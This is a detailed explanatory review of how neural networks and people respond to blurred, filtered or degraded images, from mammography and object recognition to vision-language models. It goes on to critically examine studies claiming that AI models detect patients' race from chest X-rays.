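Here ŷ is the yes-or-no answer of reader r on case n at filter strength s, and g is the type of lesion. The logistic function σ turns the sum in the brackets into a probability of answering yes. The term b_g is the general tendency to say yes for that lesion type, μₙ adjusts for the case, ν_rg is the reader's own tendency for that lesion type, and γ_sg is the effect of the filter. If the first three terms add up to 0, the reader says yes half the time when γ_sg is 0 and 27 per cent of the time when it is −1.

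The estimate of γ shows how much filtering lowers a reader's confidence that a lesion is malignant, whether or not the reader is right. To measure correctness, Makino and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate answers for malignant and nonmalignant cases, and compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

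They analysed microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft tissue lesions (masses, asymmetries and distortions of the tissue) are much less localised.

| Lesion type | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp exams | Networks retrained on filtered exams |
|---|---|---|---|
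| Microcalcifications | Confidence and separation fall | Confidence and separation fall | Both still fall, but slightly less |
| Soft tissue lesions | Almost no change | Confidence and separation fall | Confidence falls less, separation holds |

The result for microcalcifications is inconclusive because filtering worsened the performance of both the networks and the radiologists. For soft tissue lesions, the networks were sensitive to detail that the radiologists did not need, and Makino and colleagues conclude that networks and radiologists use different features.

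The retrained networks separated malignant from nonmalignant soft tissue cases about as well as networks using sharp exams, so the task doesn't require fine detail. Makino and colleagues attribute most of the original networks' drop in performance to the mismatch between training and test images. This explanation makes it less likely that the networks had found evidence of cancer in fine detail that radiologists overlook. But the original networks did depend on fine detail somehow, since their answers changed without it, perhaps only because it had always been present in the background of their training images.

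The finding about radiologists is based on exams with only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the ten radiologists gave about 33 judgements of such lesions at each of the nine strengths. With so few judgements, a moderate loss of skill could go unnoticed.

### Why pooling the lesion types hid the difference

When the team analysed both types of lesion together, radiologists and networks seemed about equally robust to filtering, but combining the lesions can hide a difference between the two groups. Suppose a filter lowers the radiologists' score by 0.4 on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, while it lowers the networks' score by 0.2 on both. With equal numbers of each lesion, both average scores fall by 0.2.

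Makino and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. Avoiding it takes medical knowledge, because the groups have to reflect how doctors diagnose. Each group also needs enough cases. Only four malignant breasts showed the tissue distortions, too few to analyse separately, which is one reason to group these with masses and asymmetries.

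### Where the networks' fine detail lies

In a further experiment, seven radiologists read 120 of the exams unfiltered. In the breasts they judged malignant, they marked the most suspicious regions, up to three per view. Makino and colleagues then blurred the inside of these regions, everything outside them, or the whole image, and gave the blurred images to the networks trained on sharp exams.

For soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the regions the radiologists had marked harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring inside them had only a limited effect. For microcalcifications, the effect depended on the strength of the blur. Mild blur inside the marked regions did about as much harm as mild blur everywhere, so the networks were mainly using detail in these regions. As the blur got stronger, the harm from blurring inside levelled off, but the harm from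 blurring outside kept growing.

This suggests that the fine detail the networks depend on for soft tissue lesions is scattered across the image. But the regions were boxes of about 250 by 250 pixels, and a mammogram is usually thousands of pixels high, so blurring the outside changes far more of the image than blurring the inside. Blurring boxes of the same size elsewhere in the breast would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the blurred area alone.

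The experiment also doesn't show what the scattered detail is. It could be a signal, such as a texture of the whole breast that accompanies cancer, or an artefact, such as the grain of a particular machine. We can't tell which from radiologists' lack of interest in a region.

### Networks that give one answer to almost everything

The first careful comparisons with people used photographs of everyday objects. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) compared how well students and three networks sorted such photographs into 16 categories. The students saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain. A small amount of noise added to the photographs lowered the students' accuracy from 80.5 to 75.1 per cent. The accuracy of the best network, VGG-16, fell from 89.9 to 44.0 per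 cent, and that of the weakest, AlexNet, fell from 70.0 to 19.3 per cent.

With more noise, the networks stopped spreading their answers over the categories. At one level, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3 per cent of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 85.7 per cent, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues measured this collapse with the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

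where pᵢ is the share of answers that name category i. Entropy is 4 bits if a network uses all 16 categories equally often and 0 if it always gives the same answer. It fell close to 0 for AlexNet and GoogLeNet under the heaviest noise. The students' answers stayed well spread.

A collapse onto one answer limits accuracy, however well the network can still tell categories apart. With 16 equally common categories, AlexNet's "bottle" answers could be right for at most 6.25 per cent of all pictures. Even if all its other answers were right, its accuracy could not exceed 13.9 per cent. Yet its internal score for "dog" might still be higher for dogs than for cars, even if its score for "bottle" was higher still in both cases. An AUC computed from the dog scores would reflect this difference, but accuracy would not.

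Collapse can also inflate accuracy when one category dominates the test set, as with the program that always answers "White". Reporting accuracy for each category and how often the network gives each answer reveals this.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, found the same behaviour on ten breeds of dog. Networks trained on clean pictures assigned most of the heavily blurred or noisy ones to one or two breeds. Further training (fine-tuning) on distorted pictures reduced this tendency and raised accuracy, but the networks were still much less accurate than the 15 people who took part. The training set had only 25 photographs per breed, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

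The scoring may also have favoured people at the milder levels. Each picture appeared first in its most degraded form, and a correct answer counted for all milder levels too. After a wrong answer, the picture came back later with less degradation. A person who guesses at random among ten breeds each time would score 10 per cent at the heaviest level but 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵) by the fifth level. A network that always names the same breed would stay at 10 per cent under the same procedure.

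These gaps in accuracy were measured in older networks. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that models now outperform people on some kinds of distortion.

### Whether models and people fail on the same pictures

Two observers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues chose noise levels at which people and networks were about equally accurate and compared which categories they confused. The confusions were similar when the task was easy and diverged as the noise increased.

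Error consistency measures such agreement picture by picture. It is Cohen's κ, computed from whether each observer got each picture right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

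Networks and people may make different errors partly because networks respond to a wider range of detail. Wolff and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Subramanian and colleagues, who found that networks are sensitive to a much wider band of spatial frequencies than people are. A disturbance outside the human band but inside the networks' band would harm only the networks, which is the pattern Makino and colleagues saw for soft tissue lesions. Subramanian and colleagues proposed that narrowing the band should make networks more robust.

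Wolff and colleagues narrowed the gap between a model and people by blurring the test pictures, without retraining the model. The model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained on captioned web images. They compared it with people on a benchmark of 17 experiments in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. They also measured shape bias on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that name one of the two objects.

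| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-H-14, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| ViT-H-14, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| ViT-H-14, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier, shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. Wolff and colleagues show that this step alone can account for why its behaviour was so human-like. The other researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures might explain it.

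Their explanation is that the blur imitates human eyesight. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. A filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds raised error consistency to 0.365, almost as much as the best blur.

Lower accuracy might explain part of the gain. A model that makes hardly any errors can't share many with people, and on this benchmark the highest possible error consistency, 0.674, requires an accuracy of 0.67. The best blur lowered the model's accuracy to exactly the human average. However, Wolff and colleagues also used an optimisation program to find the filter that maximised error consistency. Many filters would have lowered accuracy, but the one it found kept mainly low frequencies, as blurring does. They fitted this filter on the same images they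 tested it on, so its error consistency of 0.38 is probably somewhat too high.

### Recognising shapes

The blurred transformer matched people in shape bias, but that doesn't mean it recognised shapes as well as they did. A model could have a high shape bias even if it followed the shape in only a few pictures and named unrelated objects in the rest, because the measure excludes those answers.

A study in *iScience* tested shape recognition more directly. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the picture with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed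 the usual outline. No network reproduced the pattern of human results across all conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes.

The team attributes this to networks' preference for local details and textures. Research by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) complicates that account for convolutional networks. According to *Are CNNs Actually Texture Biased?*, the researchers removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting shape against texture in the same picture, and found that these networks rely heavily on local shape. Both findings can be true if a network recognises the curve of an ear but makes little use of the outline of the whole cat.

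### How the cut-off decides which cue wins

Researchers can also combine the coarse structure of one image with the fine structure of another, as in the hybrid picture of the angry man and the stern woman. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues made such hybrids from photographs of different objects, such as a coarse shark and a fine clock. They asked vision-language models which of 16 options best described the picture, and counted how often the answer named the coarse object.

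Their main experiments used a cut-off of 0.15. The coarse object supplied all frequencies below 15 per cent of the maximum, and the fine object supplied the rest. At this setting the four main models looked moderately different from one another. The two Gemma models leaned towards fine detail, while InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B leaned towards coarse structure. The team then repeated the test at other cut-offs:

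| Cut-off (share of maximum frequency) | Cycles per image | Answers naming the coarse object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | At most 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 34 | 42.1–60.4% |
| 0.3 | 67 | 92.7–96.4% |
| 0.5 and above | 112 or more | At least 99.9% |

All four models therefore switched from the fine object to the coarse one between 0.05 and 0.3. Raising the cut-off shifts some of the picture's contrast from the fine object to the coarse one, and the models largely named whichever object had more contrast. A claim that a model prefers coarse or fine structure thus holds only for a stated cut-off. A researcher who tested these models only at 0.05 could report that they rely on fine detail, but could report the opposite after testing only at 0.3.

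The way a model divides up the picture also matters. Gemma-4-E4B lets users limit the number of tokens it uses for an image. With a limit of 1,120, each token covered about 14 by 14 pixels of the hybrid, and the model named the coarse object 42.1 per cent of the time. This rose to 60.5 per cent with a limit of 280 and 80.5 per cent with a limit of 70, although the model's weights were the same. When there are fewer tokens, each one summarises a larger area, which averages out the finest detail.

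How often a model prefers a cue also doesn't measure how well it can use that cue. At the 0.15 cut-off, Qwen3.5-9B named the fine object 44.2 per cent of the time when asked a neutral question, and 58.2 per cent with the best prompt that directed it to fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues then trained a small set of extra tokens to steer the model's image processing, leaving the model unchanged. With these tokens it named the fine object 87.4 per cent of the time, so the hybrids already contained enough fine detail to identify the object.

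Even a stated cut-off can be ambiguous. Oliva and colleagues define it as the frequency at which half the contrast remains, Makino and colleagues use the frequency at which 61 per cent remains, and Gavrikov and colleagues use a sharp boundary. Blur widths are even harder to compare because their effect depends on the size of the picture. Wolff and colleagues' best blur has a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels on pictures 224 pixels wide. By Makino and colleagues' definition, its cut-off is 224/(2π × 2.5), or about 14 cycles per image.

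### Whether human failure is the right benchmark

Gavrikov and colleagues also showed their hybrids to people, who chose the coarse object 79.5 per cent of the time, while no model exceeded 61.0 per cent under default settings. This gap could mean that people see the images differently from models, but it could also come from the viewing conditions. Participants used their own mobile devices at uncontrolled distances, and the fine part of a hybrid fades on a small or distant screen. The Gemma model limited to 70 tokens matched the human figure, so a coarser view of the image is enough to produce it.

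How easily people see a pattern depends on its cycles per degree of the visual field, which change with viewing distance. In the laboratory study by Geirhos and colleagues, each picture spanned 3 degrees, so a pattern of 34 cycles per image had about 11 cycles per degree. At a third of the distance, the picture would span about 9 degrees and the same pattern would have about 4 cycles per degree, which people see much more easily. A claim that people can't read an image is therefore incomplete without the picture's size and the viewing distance. The display also matters, because a screen can show a filtered image as blank even though its pattern is intact.

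Viewing time varies just as much between studies. The students in Tübingen saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so someone who failed might have succeeded with more time. Dodge and Karam's participants could look at the examples again and spent about six seconds on a clean picture. The radiologists in the mammogram study chose their own equipment and could zoom in.

To keep the comparison fair, Makino and colleagues judged radiologists and networks against their own results on unfiltered exams, not directly against each other. Earlier research had found that radiologists notice simulated motion blur from 0.4 millimetres. Three of the filter strengths were below that, and the conclusions held when these were excluded. They also held for two network designs, one that zooms in on suspicious regions and one that processes several views together, as radiologists do.

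Practice is harder to equalise. Engineers can retrain a network on thousands of blurred mammograms, but nobody trained the radiologists this way, and Makino and colleagues consider it impractical. People don't always need practice to do well, however. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an artificial distortion that their participants had very probably never seen before. At one strength, people recognised 75.3 per cent of the pictures and the networks 38.3 per cent.

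On microcalcifications, networks retrained on blurred exams were less affected by the blur than the radiologists were. Makino and colleagues see this as a possible advantage in the clinic, where movement sometimes blurs mammograms. The networks may have learned to recognise smeared calcium deposits, which radiologists might also manage with practice, or they may have used something else in the breast that survives blurring. The radiologists' difficulty with the blurred exams doesn't show which of these happened, and it isn't evidence that the networks used an artefact.

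People's success on degraded images, like a model's, is stronger evidence than their failure, because people who fail may only lack the eyesight, time or practice to use what remains in the picture. When people can't identify a label even from the intact images, such as which collection a chest X-ray comes from, their failure on the degraded ones is no evidence of what the degradation removed.

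## Predicting race from degraded chest X-rays

Radiologists can't tell a patient's race even from an intact chest X-ray, so the evidence has to come from the models' scores and how the experimenters obtained them.

Gichoya and colleagues studied the question because earlier work had found that diagnostic models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male ones, although the models received only the X-ray. A model that can recognise race in the pixels could produce such a gap. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, gave most of the detailed figures a year before publication, and the two versions don't always agree.

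### Scores on intact images

The team used three large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Boston (228,915 images of 53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (223,414 images of 65,400 patients) and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta (227,872 images of 90,518 patients). The labels were Asian, Black and White. The team left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that category differently. Each AUC measures how well a model separates one group from the other two.

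The published AUCs for Black patients are:

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The lowest score for any group at an unfamiliar hospital was 0.914, for Asian patients at Emory, who make up under 4 per cent of that collection. The preprint's figures for these tests differ from the published ones by less than 0.05. Models also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.96 per scan), neck X-rays (about 0.92) and mammograms. The mammogram result varies more between versions. The published AUC is 0.81 per examination, while the preprint has 0.84 in one place and 0.91 in another.

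### Resolution, filters and patches

For the resolution, filter, clipping and patch experiments, the team retrained networks on degraded MIMIC-CXR images. The preprint lists the AUC at each resolution:

| Pixels per side | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
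| 160 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The published curve covers image sizes from a single pixel to 320 by 320. Its scores are likewise above 0.95 from 160 by 160 upwards and still better than chance at 4 by 4.

The 4 by 4 result is striking but modest. By Austin and Steyerberg's formula, a single measurement gives an AUC of 0.63 if its average differs between two groups by 0.47 standard deviations. That gap is almost the same as in the invented example of two classes one grey level apart. Almost any coarse difference between the groups' images could be enough to produce the result.

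The team filtered the images by setting every frequency outside a circle to zero (low-pass) or every frequency inside it (high-pass). Low-pass scores dropped markedly only when the circle's size was down to about 10. High-pass scores stayed high up to a size of about 100, well past the size at which the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. These sizes are diameters in the preprint's methods but radii in a caption, so the low-pass cut-off is either 5 or 10 cycles per image. On images 224 pixels wide, the high-pass filter at size 100 removed everything below either 50 or 100 cycles.

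The preprint also has results for networks that received only one ring of frequencies, here for White patients against the rest:

| Ring of frequencies kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.86 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.86 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.87 |
| 75 to 100 | 0.85 |
| 100 to 125 | 0.84 |
| 125 to 150 | 0.75 |

When all frequencies between 10 and 150 were removed, the model still scored 0.82. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that features relevant to race are present throughout the frequency spectrum. They are right that such features are present throughout, but there needn't be many separate ones. A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, so the outline of a collarbone or the border of the exposed area could leave a trace in all six rings.

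The team tested whether the networks relied on bone density by capping brightness at 60 per cent of the maximum. Retrained networks still reached 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert for Black patients, so they didn't need the brightest pixels. The team acknowledges that it couldn't check how much bone remained visible.

For the patch experiment, they divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blanking any one square hardly mattered, with AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for White patients against the rest. They then enlarged a single square to full size and trained a network on that alone:

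| Position in the image | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

According to the published article, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole image in most cases. That holds for the top row, but the middle row is about 0.1 lower and the bottom centre isn't far above chance. Hospitals often place text markers in the top corners, but the top centre square did just as well, so corner markers can't be the only cue.

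### Noise, blur and masks

The noise, blur and masking results come from test-time degradation. The preprint's supplement lists these AUCs:

| Test images | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| With added noise | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Blurred | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Most influential region covered | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Lungs removed | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
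| Only the lungs kept | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The main text of both versions gives different figures: 0.74 to 0.80 for noise and 0.64 to 0.72 for blur. The text's range for blur is the same as the table's range for noise, so somebody may have mislabelled a row. The figures for covering the most influential region also conflict. The preprint's text gives values above 0.86, although its table includes 0.79, and the published article gives 0.67 or higher. All of these figures are above chance, but the exact size of the drops is not reliable enough to base an argument on.

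The two designs are useful for different questions. A hospital that wants to remove race from its X-rays before training a new diagnostic model needs the retraining results, because the new model will adapt to whatever remains. Those results are discouraging, since networks recovered race at every resolution that might still be useful for diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues themselves warn that making models "colorblind" may be impossible in medical imaging.

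The noise and blur experiments tested one race classifier that had already been trained on intact X-rays. They show that enough of its cues survive to keep it above chance, but they can't show how much information about race a blurred X-ray contains. Networks retrained on heavily low-pass filtered images did well on them, whereas this classifier fell to 0.72 or lower on blurred images. The two filters may differ in strength, but some of the drop probably occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the classifier, rather than because information was lost.

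The same problem affects the lung experiment. An image with everything but the lungs removed looks very different from an ordinary X-ray, and Jain and colleagues found that large blank areas can distort a network's predictions. The low scores for lungs alone are therefore weak evidence that the lungs contain less information about race than the rest of the chest.

### The case against an artefact

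Gichoya and colleagues argue that their models don't depend on imaging quirks or on an obvious difference between patients. They rely heavily on external validation. A model that had learned one hospital's imaging practices should fail at another, but their models' performance hardly dropped. This rules out a cue found only in Boston, but the models could still be using a practice that several American teaching hospitals share.

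The direction of the beam could be such a habit. Staff usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, and use a portable machine to X-ray patients too ill to stand from front to back. Suppose that at every hospital 60 per cent of Black patients' X-rays and 40 per cent of White patients' are front-to-back. A model that uses only the view would then have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.60 at every hospital, including those it was not trained on. But a single yes-or-no cue would have to differ between the groups by 96 percentage points to reach an AUC of 0.98, so no plausible difference in views explains the full result.

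They also point out that within MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert all patients went through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race", but they assumed this independence rather than measuring it. Their better evidence is that models trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site also did well, so the scanner's identity is unlikely to be the main cue. The models could still be using differences in how staff operate the same machine, such as exposure, positioning and how tightly they frame the chest.

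The remaining steps concern the patients:

| Information given to the model instead of the image | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | Up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

All of these are far below the image models' scores. Image models also scored 0.92 to 0.99 within separate bands of body mass index, and 0.91 to 0.95 on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. So neither body mass index nor the listed diseases can account for the scores on intact images.

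However, a patient record contains much less information than an X-ray. Two people with the same body mass index can have quite different shoulders, fat and muscle, and a label such as "enlarged heart" is only a yes or a no. The 4 by 4 images also did only about as well as the combined patient data, with 0.63 to 0.66 on MIMIC-CXR for the images and 0.65 on the Emory collection for the patient data. Age, sex and build all affect the coarse pattern of light and dark in a chest X-ray, so differences in these traits between racial groups might be enough to explain the 4 by 4 result, though nobody has tested this directly.

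A summary table in the published article lists an AUC of only 0.75 for a model trained on MIMIC-CXR data with disease equally distributed across the groups, which fits the paper's argument poorly. The main text doesn't discuss this result. Balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain the low AUC, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

The argument's greatest weakness is that it works by elimination, and almost everything the team measured and ruled out describes the patient. The team accepts scanner settings and technicians' habits as possible explanations but considers them insufficient by themselves. Nobody can know how much they contribute without measuring them.

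### Grey values and acquisition settings

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed all anatomy from the images. For each of 298,827 chest X-rays from three academic health centres and MIMIC-CXR, they calculated the percentage of pixels with each grey value. These percentages show how much of the image is dark, medium or bright but not where, so shuffling the pixels at random would leave them unchanged.

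Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, predicted race from this list alone with an AUC of 0.772. A simple neural network reached 0.692. Even without spatial information, the trees did better than the preprint's networks did with 16 by 16 images.

A model can therefore predict race moderately well from an image with no visible ribs or lungs. Average brightness doesn't seem to be enough, because Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of 0.5 when they tried average pixel thresholds for different tissues. The useful information is probably in the shape of the brightness distribution, such as how many pixels fall in a narrow range of mid-greys.

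A list of an X-ray's grey values doesn't show anatomy, but their distribution still depends on the thickness of the chest wall, the size of the lungs and how much of the frame the body fills, as well as on exposure, tube voltage and contrast processing. Burns and colleagues repeated their analysis within groups defined by scanner model, exposure and voltage, as well as by age, sex and body mass index. Such comparisons are the right way to separate these causes, but they only work for causes that were recorded.

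Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Nature Communications), studied the settings used to take X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite the paper as evidence that technical parameters such as the view contribute a lot to race detection. Lotter also reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, according to Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Since those thresholds depend on the view and not on the patient's race, part of that gap must have come from how staff took the X-rays.

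*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models distinguish racial groups through acquisition-related confounders and not through anatomy. Its software describes differences between sets of X-rays by captioning small samples from each set, having a language model propose differences, and scoring each proposal on all the images.

This method can find an acquisition difference, but it is poorly suited to ruling out an anatomical one, because it could easily miss a subtle difference in bone or soft tissue. It can only propose differences that are apparent from captions or a glance at a grid of X-rays, whereas radiologists could not see the cues in the high-pass experiments. On test sets where Shen and colleagues knew the true difference, the program's top answer was right 47 per cent of the time, and 23 per cent on the hardest sets.

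### Encoding race and using it for a diagnosis

Training a network to predict race shows what information about race the images contain, but patients are more affected by whether a network trained to detect disease also responds to race. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues tested this by training a network to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, freezing everything except its last layer, and training a new last layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that diagnostic models probably learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

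The main text of the published article no longer includes the experiment. It still concludes that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an early version of their 2023 paper, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) object that the frozen-feature test can't support that conclusion, because the diagnostic layer may ignore race even if a new layer can find it. They compare the test to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the new layer predicted race no better than chance, that would show that the model doesn't use race in diagnosis (at least if the new layer is flexible enough), but a high score doesn't show that it does.

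Sutariya and Petersen therefore ran the same test on two networks that had never learned to detect disease, one with random weights and one trained on everyday photographs. If these networks encode race as well as a diagnostic network does, then the diagnostic network's encoding is not evidence that it learned race by learning to diagnose. They report that the diagnostic networks performed similarly to the one trained on photographs, and infer that such models use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

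*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* describes three networks trained to estimate breast density from mammograms, some on data without variation in race. New race classifiers built on the three networks had AUCs of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.79, with no substantial difference between them. A network trained directly on race reached 0.95. The comparison serves as a control because a network trained without variation in race could not have learned race as a shortcut for density, yet race was just as easy to recover from it.

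The 0.86 figure also seems to depend on the set-up. Sutariya and Petersen trained the same type of network, DenseNet-121, to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and added a race classifier. They kept one frontal image per patient, varied the training images by rotating and flipping them, and balanced the test set so that each disease was equally common in four racial and ethnic groups. Their average race AUC was only 0.639.

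They credit good practice for the low baseline, and the balanced test set probably helped, because it prevents a classifier from guessing race from disease. Leakage may have raised the preprint's figure by letting the classifier recognise patients it had seen in training. The supplement describes the split for this experiment only as random, but specifies a split by patient for the resolution experiment. The preprint's companion experiment used a network trained to re-identify patients, so its AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90 for race are hard to interpret for the same reason.

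Sutariya and Petersen's main aim was to find out whether preprocessing reduces the encoding of race. They averaged the results over five training runs:

| Preprocessing | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnostic AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Blanking everything outside the lungs and a margin | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
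| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

They recommend cropping, which lowered the race AUC on CheXpert by 0.03 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The evidence for this is weak. On MIMIC-CXR cropping didn't lower the race AUC, so the features encode race as strongly as before, and the lower score on CheXpert may only mean that the race classifier transferred less well. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but grew from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR. They also never trained a whole network to predict race from cropped images, so the experiment doesn't show that cropping removes information about race from the images.

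### Evidence that diagnostic models use race

The best-known evidence that models use racial information comes from *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by a group at MIT that includes several members of the original team. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different tasks, settings and training methods. For each model, they measured how well a new last layer could predict race, age or sex, and how much the model's error rate differed between groups. For fluid around the lungs, they compared the rates of missed cases in Black and White patients.

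Models that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 for this task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that encoding demographic information is different from using it, but they take the correlation as a sign that models use it as a shortcut. Trafton is more careful in the university's own account, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, and reports that the models "may be using" this information.

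The caution is justified because a common cause can produce a correlation across models. Some training settings may make a network pick up more of all the information in the images, including view and exposure, which would raise both its race score and its error gap.

Their attempts to correct the models come closer to an intervention. One family of methods penalises a network during training if a second network can predict the patient's group from the first one's features. These methods closed much of the gap at the original hospital while keeping a similar diagnostic AUC, as one would expect if the model had been using race. But methods that give more weight to the worst-served group, without removing anything from the features, also closed the gap. The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models that were fairer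 on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere.

Lotfinia and colleagues found that error rates can differ between racial groups even when a model has no learned sensitivity to race. They trained 117 simple classifiers on the frozen features of nine public networks, one for each combination of network and 13 findings, and compared racial groups within each hospital. On MIMIC-CXR, the group with the most false alarms had a median of 12 more per 100 healthy images than the group with the fewest. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in AUC for any classifier, though with these sample sizes the test would typically have missed AUC differences below about 0.08.

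They then repeated the comparison with a network with random weights. Its median gap in false alarms, averaged within hospitals, was 0.093, compared with 0.092 for the public networks and 0.096 for networks trained on racially balanced data. The random network hadn't learned anything, so a gap in error rates is poor evidence that a network has learned about race.

This doesn't rule out the models' using race either. Suppose a diagnostic model adds a fixed amount to the score of every patient it recognises as White. The ranking within each group stays the same, so the AUC for each group does too, but White patients get more false alarms. A difference in other illnesses or in exposure could shift the scores the same way. The simple classifier on top of the random features may have learned such a shift, since those features still carry information about brightness and coarse shape.

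A more direct test would change a patient's apparent race in an X-ray, leave everything else alone, and check whether the diagnosis changes. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) proposes to do this with generated images. The method assumes that race and the other factors behind an image, such as anatomy and imaging conditions, are independent. This is a serious problem here because if Black patients in the training data have more front-to-back X-rays, the generator may learn to change the view along with the race. A changed diagnosis would then show only that the diagnostic model responds to the view.

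The issue persists in newer, larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a chest X-ray model on five public collections and found that it missed disease more often in Black and female patients, with larger gaps than radiologists had. Its features also revealed race far better than radiologists could judge it. Finding both in the same model doesn't establish that one causes the other.

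### How much the known cues explain

If the identified cues are independent and normally distributed, the squares of their standardised differences d add up. The grey-value counts (AUC 0.772) have a d² of 1.12, and age, sex, disease and body build together (AUC 0.65) have a d² of 0.30. The sum, 1.42, gives a combined AUC of roughly 0.80. These figures come from different collections, and the true combined AUC is probably lower because the cues surely overlap, since body build affects grey values.

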